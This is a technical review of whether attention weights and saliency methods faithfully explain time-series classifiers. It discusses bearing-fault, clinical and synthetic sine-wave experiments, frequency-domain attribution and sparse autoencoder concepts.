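Engineers sometimes know where a fault is, so they can check attention against it. Kim, Lee and colleagues drilled small holes in the bearings of a test pump and recorded its vibrations with two sensors for their 2025 paper, *Interpretable Sensor Importance-Based Multi-Sensor Integration for Condition Monitoring of Rotating Machinery*. A Transformer processed each sensor's signal separately. A small convolutional network then gave each sensor a weight, and a classifier used the weighted signals to identify the fault.

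Kim and colleagues trained the model at pump speeds of 20 and 30 turns per second and tested it at four speeds in between, where it was 99.5% accurate. The sensor near the drive-end bearing received an average attention weight of 0.64, and the other sensor received 0.36. They note that this fits the pump's layout, because fault impacts are stronger near that bearing.

With only two sensors, a random ranking would put the better one first half the time. The weights also multiply the sensors' features before further layers process them, and those layers could magnify the signal with the smaller weight. The study did not mute one sensor at a time, which would have shown how much the diagnosis relied on each. Kim and colleagues ran the pump once per condition, so the similar weights they found across samples don't show that another run, or another pump, would give the same result.

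They used attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, to find the moments that influenced the Transformer's output. The resulting map highlighted regular bursts in the vibration, and the rhythm of these bursts matched known fault frequencies. But rollout leaves out the convolutional network that sets the sensor weights and the classifier that identifies the fault, so it can't show that the highlighted bursts determined the weights or the predicted fault.

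### Clinical checks

Doctors can compare attention weights with medical knowledge. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, describes a model that predicts the depth of anaesthesia from brain waves and gave slow waves more weight when anaesthesia was deeper, as physiology would suggest. The review counts this as genuine interpretability, but notes that a large weight on one moment doesn't show that the moment caused the prediction. The agreement with physiology is evidence that the weights are plausible, but not that they are faithful to how the model makes its predictions.

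*LEAP-LLM* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, using a model that answers questions about heart traces. It averages the attention on each of the 12 leads within each phase of the heartbeat, then subtracts the pattern for people with normal traces from the pattern for patients who have had heart attacks. This removes attention that the model gives to every heartbeat. The paper describes the remaining differences as evidence of selectivity, but says that attention weights "do not establish causal importance".

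Clinical heat maps can also mislead because of how a model normalizes the weights. In *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, the weights for each variable sum to 1 over a patient's stay in intensive care. The study ranks variables by their weights on a given day to find the most influential ones. Over 14 days, an important variable with steady weights would get about 0.07 a day, so it would rank below an unimportant one on the last day if that one's weights happened to peak then at 0.3. Readers can use these weights to compare days for one variable, but not to compare the importance of different variables.

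Another check that doesn't require a known answer is to retrain the model and see whether its attention weights change. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) compared text classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Their attention weights varied considerably, most of all on the diabetes summaries, where Wiegreffe and Pinter found the same problem. Averaging the network's parameters during training made the weights more stable. If two equally good models produce different attention maps for the same patient, a doctor shouldn't treat either map as a fact about the patient, although each could still accurately describe its own model.

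*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) deals with this variation by averaging over 165 trained models, one for each of 15 random seeds on each of 11 data splits. The models use events such as blinks and head movements to detect when someone wearing a sensor switches tasks. The study applies Integrated Gradients to the attention weights themselves, with a baseline of all-zero weights. This baseline gives a nearly neutral output of 0.424, but it isn't a possible set of attention weights, because those must sum to 1.

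Averaging over training runs makes it less likely that a pattern comes from one unusual run, but hides how much the runs disagree. The known events are also not fully independent evidence, because annotators marked the task changes from visible behaviour, which often included head movements. A model that relies on head movements may therefore have learned what the annotators looked for.

The best clinical results come from combining attention with gradients. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes from hospital records. To score each explanation, they removed the inputs it ranked as important, then those it ranked as unimportant, and combined the two effects. The gradient-weighted attention method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond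 Attention Visualization* beat a random ranking in all six combinations of model and task. It beat Integrated Gradients in four and was about 15 times as fast.

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is effective "when leveraged properly", but they did not test raw attention weights, so much of that effectiveness may come from the gradients. They also recommend adding attention to recurrent models, saying it doesn't reduce accuracy. That holds for most of their measures, but the F1 score for the diabetes complication fell from 0.168 to 0.057.

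### Why masking can't check the whole ranking

Suppose that masking each of four inputs on its own changes a forecast by 8, 5, 1 and 0, and that their attention weights are 0.3, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05. Masking the two inputs with the largest weights would have a much greater effect than masking the two with the smallest, so attention would pass the test even though the largest weight isn't on the input that affects the forecast most. Joshi and Hauskrecht's test has the same limitation, since it doesn't check the order of the top three variables or of the 31 between the top and bottom groups.

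Masking every input separately would give a complete ranking, but it handles redundant inputs as poorly as leave-one-out does. If a patient's record contains two similar blood pressure readings, both might rank near the bottom when removed one at a time, while one might have the highest attention weight. Researchers know that both readings contain the signal when the data is synthetic, but in a real record they can't tell from the disagreement whether the attention weights or the removal scores are wrong.

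Rest periods partly solve this problem, because they mark parts of a recording that contain no evidence. Researchers could create a similar check in other recordings by adding a sensor channel that contains only noise. An explanation that ranked this channel highly would be wrong about where the evidence came from. But a large attention weight on the noise would not prove that the model used it, because the channel could be an attention sink, like BERT's separator token.

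## Does attention reveal latent features such as frequency and phase?

Researchers know which part of a series a map should highlight when the series contains a planted box or a rest period. If two classes differ only in frequency, no particular part of the series distinguishes them, so researchers have no correct location to compare the map against.

### A shape has a position and a frequency doesn't

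According to *ShapeX* (2025), the classical definition ties a shapelet closely to one class. Suppose a slow wave runs for 300 time steps, and in one class a fast wave replaces it from step 120 to step 180. A good heat map would highlight those 60 steps.

Now suppose the slow wave fills every series of one class and the fast wave fills every series of the other. Over the eight steps shown in the table, the slow wave completes one cycle and the fast wave completes three.

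| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Fast wave | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 1 | −0.71 |

Both series contain the same eight values in a different order. In this pair, the value at either step 3 or step 7 is enough to identify the class. But if each series can start anywhere in its cycle, no fixed step identifies the class, and there is no reason for a map to highlight one stretch over another.

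### Ten simulations and six classifiers

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (2023), tested four ways of explaining a trained classifier: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. They concluded that all four fail systematically when the class depends on a latent feature. That workshop paper included no attention model. They added the AttentionLSTM, along with a temporal convolutional network and a set of real recordings, in *What about the Latent Space?*

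Both papers use ten simulations. Each series has 300 time steps and consists of one sine wave or a sum of ten, plus noise. In a sum, the amplitude decreases steadily from the first wave to the last. In four simulations, the class depends on a shapelet of 60 steps, placed at the start, in the middle, at the end or at random. The other six cover frequency, phase and amplitude, with a one-wave and a ten-wave version of each.

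For these six, Schröder and colleagues drew the deciding feature from a different distribution for each class and the other features from the same distribution for both. The two classes' frequency ranges overlap, so some errors are unavoidable when frequency is the deciding feature. The phase ranges don't overlap, and the largest amplitude is 1 in one class and 3 in the other.

The table gives accuracy for each group of simulations. "Guided" marks saliency-guided training, the method that repeatedly masks inputs with small gradients.

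| Classifier | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.516 | 0.998 |
| LSTM, guided | 0.824 | 0.908 | 0.535 | 0.916 |
| Convolutional network | 0.622 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.998 |
| Convolutional network, guided | 0.872 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.744 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| AttentionLSTM | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.951 | 1.000 |

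The AttentionLSTM is the only classifier above 0.93 in every group. Schröder and colleagues advise that convolutional networks are more reliable than LSTMs, but these figures clearly support that only for phase. On shapelets, the plain LSTM did better than two of the three convolutional models.

### Why the plain LSTM fails on phase

The plain LSTM did little better than guessing on phase. One likely reason is that frequency also varies between series, so the end of a series doesn't reveal its phase. For example, a wave that is shifted by a quarter of a cycle and completes 5 cycles ends at the same point in the cycle as an unshifted wave that completes 5.25. Only the start of the series shows the shift directly, and a plain LSTM may have lost that information 300 steps later.

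Input-cell attention could help even if its weights were all equal, because the cell would then receive the running averages of the series. For the slow wave in the table, these are 0, 0.35, 0.57, 0.60, 0.48, 0.28, 0.10 and 0. Shifting the wave by half a cycle reverses the sign of every value, and so of every average. The averages therefore retain information about how the wave started, which the LSTM can use to determine the phase long after the first steps.

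Saliency-guided training adds no such route for early inputs, which fits its result of 0.535. Only phase distinguishes the classes in these series, so the comparison is good evidence that input-cell attention lets an LSTM use phase. But equal attention weights could be enough to do this, so the accuracy with input-cell attention is weak evidence about the heat map.

### What the weights can display

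Trained weights won't be equal, but with input-cell attention the score of a time step depends only on the value at that step. Suppose a single hop has learned a score of twice the value (an invented number). The final weights for the two waves are then:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
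| Fast wave | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Both waves have the same eight values in different orders, and the same is true of their weights. The final average is 0.70 for both, so the LSTM can distinguish the waves only by the earlier averages.

On a longer series, such a map would have a bright band at every peak. A reader could work out the frequency from the number of bands and the phase from their position, but could do the same from a plot of the series itself. The bands would also appear if the model had learned to classify amplitude and ignored frequency. They would even appear before training, because random attention parameters also turn a repeating series into a repeating map. The spacing of the bands comes from the input, so it gives no evidence of what the model uses.

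Amplitude is different because a single time step can be enough to identify the class. In the one-wave simulation, ignoring the noise, values above 1 occur only in the class with amplitude 3, so a large weight on a value of 2.5 marks such a step. The attention map would be less helpful for the other class, because identifying it depends on no value in the whole series exceeding 1.

The same limit can affect shapelets. If an inserted stretch has the same amplitude as the wave around it and differs only in frequency, its values cover the same range, so the final weights won't distinguish it from the rest of the wave. A shapelet with unusually large values would be easy to highlight.

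### Turning scores for time steps into scores for phase

Schröder and colleagues name Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and input-cell attention as potential candidates for refinement into methods that score latent features. The calculation is easiest to see with plain gradients, and it shows that attention weights are a weaker starting point. For a wave $x_t=A\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$ and a class score $S$, the chain rule gives

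$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\varphi}=\sum_t\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t}\,A\cos(\omega t+\varphi).$$

Each derivative $\partial S/\partial x_t$ is an ordinary gradient score with its sign kept. Multiplying each derivative by the effect of a small phase shift on $x_t$ and summing over the steps gives the shift's effect on the class score. Similar sums give scores for frequency and amplitude, if the wave's formula is known.

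If we replace the derivatives with attention weights, the phase score of the slow wave is exactly zero. Each value between the peak and the trough occurs once as the wave rises and once as it falls. Both time steps get the same weight, but a phase shift moves their values in opposite directions, so their contributions cancel. This happens for any weights that depend only on the value, however well the model classifies phase.

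For amplitude, the terms don't cancel, and with the weights in the table they sum to 0.70 for the slow wave. This sum still isn't the effect of amplitude on the prediction, because the weights leave out everything the LSTM and the output layer do. They would still leave it out if several neighbouring steps were scored together.

### Is input-cell attention a suitable saliency method?

*What about the Latent Space?* calls input-cell attention "a suitable saliency method for time series classification" in its introduction, but its abstract lists it only among the candidates for refinement. Schröder and colleagues also describe the AttentionLSTM's results as consistently reliable, and recommend models like it, with built-in explanations, when other methods give poor or uninformative maps.

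The accuracies support the weaker claim, at least for the classifier, but they can't establish the stronger claim about the maps. A map's performance depends partly on the rule for combining the weights from all the steps. Summing them favours the start of the series, where phase is also easiest to see, so a summed map could look right on the phase simulations even if the model's weights were all equal.

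Schröder and colleagues recommend checking maps with faithfulness and sanity scores, but both need care here. If a faithfulness test removes 30 of the 300 values of a clean wave, the other 270 still determine its frequency, so the prediction may stay the same no matter which values were removed. If the test replaces the removed values with zeros, the prediction may change because regularly spaced zeros add new frequencies to the wave.

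A sanity test typically scrambles a model's learned parameters and checks whether its maps change. Scrambling the LSTM and the output layer would ruin the predictions but leave the map of input-cell weights unchanged. Scrambling the attention parameters $W_1$ and $W_2$ as well would usually change the map, but the map would still repeat with the period of the wave. Schröder and colleagues suggest comparing only the structure of the maps, because the other parts of the usual similarity index are meant for images, but with a periodic series much of that structure comes from the input.

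When maps are hard to read, they suggest showing a counterfactual, a similar series from the other class. In their simulations, the Native Guide method produced examples in which the difference in peaks was visible for both amplitude and phase. A reader can see a shifted wave much more easily when both versions are on the same plot. Finally, they recommend calculating features such as frequency beforehand and training the classifier on those, so that an ordinary saliency score applies to a named feature.

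### Faults in bearings

The real vibration recordings come from a public Case Western Reserve University collection used to develop ways of detecting faulty bearings. A damaged spot in a bearing causes impacts that repeat at a rate set by the bearing's geometry and speed, so engineers know which frequencies to expect.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionLSTM | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.961 |
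| Temporal convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Convolutional network, guided | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.980 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for the two classes, so it isn't inflated when one class is much larger. If F1 refers to the larger class, the AttentionLSTM's three scores imply that this class makes up about 89% of the recordings, so always choosing it would give an accuracy of about 0.89. They also imply that the AttentionLSTM misclassified about 6% or 7% of the smaller class. It was a good classifier, but weaker than the other two.

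The bearing data is also weaker evidence than the simulations about which features the models use. In the simulations, only one feature differs between the classes. Damaged bearings often vibrate more strongly as well as at different frequencies, so a model might recognize them by amplitude rather than frequency, and its accuracy alone can't show which it used.

### Explaining a model in frequencies

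If a time step is the wrong unit for an explanation, we can ask for scores in another unit. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, do this without retraining the model:

1. Take a classifier $M$ that expects a time series $x$, and a reversible transformation $F$. The Fourier transform, for example, turns a series into the strengths and phases of waves at different frequencies.
2. Build a new model $M'(z)=M(F^{-1}(z))$, which accepts frequencies, turns them back into a time series and passes that to the original classifier.
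3. Compute $z=F(x)$ and apply an ordinary method, such as DeepLIFT, to $M'$ at $z$.

$M'$ makes the same predictions as $M$, but each score is for a frequency. Rezaei and Liu demonstrate this on FordA, a dataset of sensor recordings on which their two classifiers were about 93% accurate. DeepLIFT's map over time was complex and hard to read, while its map over frequencies had only a few dominant components.

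The same procedure works with any reversible transformation. In one synthetic test, Rezaei and Liu hid a small shapelet in a series with large, slow fluctuations. Removing inputs one at a time did not reveal the shapelet in the original series, but it did after they replaced each value with its difference from the previous one. For signals whose frequencies change over time, such as speech, they also use a transformation that represents both time and frequency.

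They assume that sparser explanations are easier to interpret, which is reasonable, but a sparse map can still be unfaithful. They measure faithfulness separately, as the share of predictions that change when every input with a non-negligible score is set to zero. This test favours maps that highlight many inputs, since erasing most of a series is likely to change the predicted class.

This shortcut doesn't work for attention weights. Inside $M'$, the original classifier still receives a time series and computes one weight per time step, so its attention weights are the same as before. Attention weights over frequencies would require a new model that attends to the spectrum directly. Even then, the scoring formula of input-cell attention would give two frequencies of equal strength the same weight, because a single-variable input contains a component's strength but not its frequency.

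### Integrated Gradients across domains

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, adapted Integrated Gradients to such transformations. The complication is that the Fourier transform gives complex numbers. Each component has a real part $p_i$ and an imaginary part $q_i$, which together determine the strength and phase of the wave at that frequency. Their method transforms both the series and a neutral baseline, then moves in a straight line from the baseline's components to those of the series. At each point it converts the components back into a time series and computes the model's derivatives. The score of component $i$ is

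$$\int_0^1\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}\,(p_i-\hat p_i)+\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i}\,(q_i-\hat q_i)\right]ds ,$$

where $f$ is the model's output, hats mark the baseline and $s$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the series. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the series and for the baseline.

They illustrate it with waves of about 1 Hz in one class and about 4 Hz in the other. The classifier is a small convolutional network that they built by hand, so its workings are known. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, another passes those above, and the network averages the positive part of each result. The time map highlights points at regular intervals, which reveals little about the filters. The frequency map highlights only the 1 Hz component for a wave from the first class and only the 4 Hz component for a wave from the second.

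The frequency map is clearer, but the choice of input and baseline made that almost inevitable. With a baseline of zero, a frequency that is absent from the series gets a score of zero, so a pure 4 Hz wave can only produce a score at 4 Hz. A model that responded to the wave's amplitude and ignored its frequency would give a map with the same single peak. A series with several waves, only one of which affects the class, is a better test because the map could then highlight the wrong one. The sparse map for FordA is more informative because those recordings contain many frequencies.

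The scores don't separate phase from strength, because the formula adds the contributions of $p_i$ and $q_i$ into one score for each frequency. If the class depended on the phase of a 4 Hz wave, the map could highlight 4 Hz but couldn't show whether its strength or its phase had mattered. A baseline with the same strength and a different phase could address this, since the scores would then add up to the change in output that the phase shift caused. Kechris and colleagues note that their method allows baselines made by altering chosen components, though their own example is filtering some out.

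Someone also has to choose the transformation. Kechris and colleagues use frequencies for a model that estimates heart rate from a wearable sensor, separate sources of brain activity for one that detects seizures, and trend and season for a forecasting model. The choice limits what the explanation can reveal. For example, Rezaei and Liu mention classes that depend on the Hurst parameter, which describes how long a series' fluctuations persist. A list of important frequencies wouldn't identify that property either.

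### Learning the components

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) learns the components from data instead of choosing a transformation. It uses a sparse autoencoder, in which an encoder network converts each series into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder network rebuilds the series from the list. Each number shows how strongly one learned component, or concept, is present. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the series accurately from few active concepts, and to ensure that the model under study gives nearly the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original.

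TimeSAE explains a prediction by switching off the concepts considered relevant, rebuilding the series and measuring the squared change in the model's output. On five combinations of dataset and model, it produced the largest change in three and came a close second to the method CounTS in the other two. Switching off a concept tends to produce a more natural series than setting time steps to zero. But a larger change isn't always a better explanation, because removing more of the series should also change the output more.

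They also tried dropping parts of the training objective on FreqShapes, a synthetic dataset with known informative positions. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve and the change in output.

| Training | Localization | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 0.741 | 2.12 |
| Without matching the model's output | 0.531 | 1.31 |
| Reconstruction and sparsity only | 0.521 | 1.21 |

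An autoencoder trained only to describe the data does much worse than one that also has to preserve the model's predictions. This makes sense because a series can contain many components that the model ignores. The exact figures may be unreliable, because Oublal and colleagues report the same two scores, with the same spreads, for forecasts on a different dataset, ETTh1.

The localization score compares the explanation with marked time steps, so it doesn't test whether any concept represents a frequency. Nor does the training require one to. A wave of unknown phase is a mixture of a sine and a cosine,

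$$\sin(\omega t+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,\sin\omega t+\sin\varphi\,\cos\omega t ,$$

so a single frequency may end up divided among several concepts that differ in phase. Oublal and colleagues can match concepts to human descriptions afterwards with a few labelled examples, but someone has to think of "frequency" as a description first. *EXCODER* (2026) takes a related approach with discrete codes, which describe a series using a finite set of learned patterns. These codes can make a representation more compact, but they too need interpretation.

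### Can one score per input be faithful?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that standard attribution scores can't faithfully explain forecasting models in general. It covers global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset instead of one prediction. It criticises "flat" attribution, which scores each variable and time without accounting for how the inputs depend on one another.

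The argument uses a series with two inputs, in which the second follows the first, $X_2=\delta X_1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. One model forecasts $f_1=\beta X_2$, using only the second input. Another forecasts $f_2=\beta X_2+\gamma X_1$, using both. A score that only measures how the average forecast varies with $X_1$ will be positive for $f_1$ too, because $X_1$ helps predict $X_2$. If $\gamma=-2\beta\delta$, the two models get the same score for $X_1$.

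In a second case there is no noise, so $X_2$ always equals $\delta X_1$. The model $f_3=\beta X_2+\gamma(X_2-\delta X_1)$ then makes the same forecasts as $f_1$ on all real data because the term in parentheses is zero, but its gradient with respect to $X_1$ is $-\gamma\delta$. The table gives the measured scores for $X_1$, which by the paper's standard should be zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and positive for $f_2$.

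| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and Dynamask replace inputs with values that suit the surrounding series. They avoid the false alarms but almost entirely miss the real effect in $f_2$. Kernel SHAP correctly separates $f_1$ from $f_2$, although the paper's proof lists SHAP among the methods that can't. The experiment doesn't test attention weights, which the paper dismisses in a clause on the grounds that they have no formal connection to conditional independence.

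Whether a gradient explains $f_3$ correctly depends on what the explanation should be faithful to. The formula for $f_3$ uses $X_1$, and its output would change if a faulty sensor broke the usual link between the inputs. A gradient correctly reflects this dependence. It is wrong only if the explanation should cover only the data the model normally receives.

Like leave-one-out, the proposed standard mishandles redundant inputs. It requires a score of zero for any input that adds nothing once the others are known. When $X_2=\delta X_1$ exactly, both inputs would therefore have to score zero, even though the forecast depends on the data.

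A clean sine wave is redundant in the same way. Its values satisfy

$$x_{t-1}+x_{t+1}=2\cos(\omega)\,x_t ,$$

and the rest of a long series is enough to work out $\omega$. Anyone who knows all the other values can therefore calculate the missing one. By the proposed standard, a perfect frequency classifier would get a blank map over time, because no single step is indispensable.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the problem is having one number per input. Its abstract attributes the failure to how methods compute the scores, not to "the scalar format itself", but it later calls the failure representational and proposes a table of influences between variables at different times. For frequency, the format need not be the obstacle. If a series is a sum of several waves whose strengths vary independently, its time steps still determine one another, but knowing the other waves doesn't reveal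 the strength of the wave that decides the class. One score per wave can then identify the deciding wave, which one score per time step can't do.
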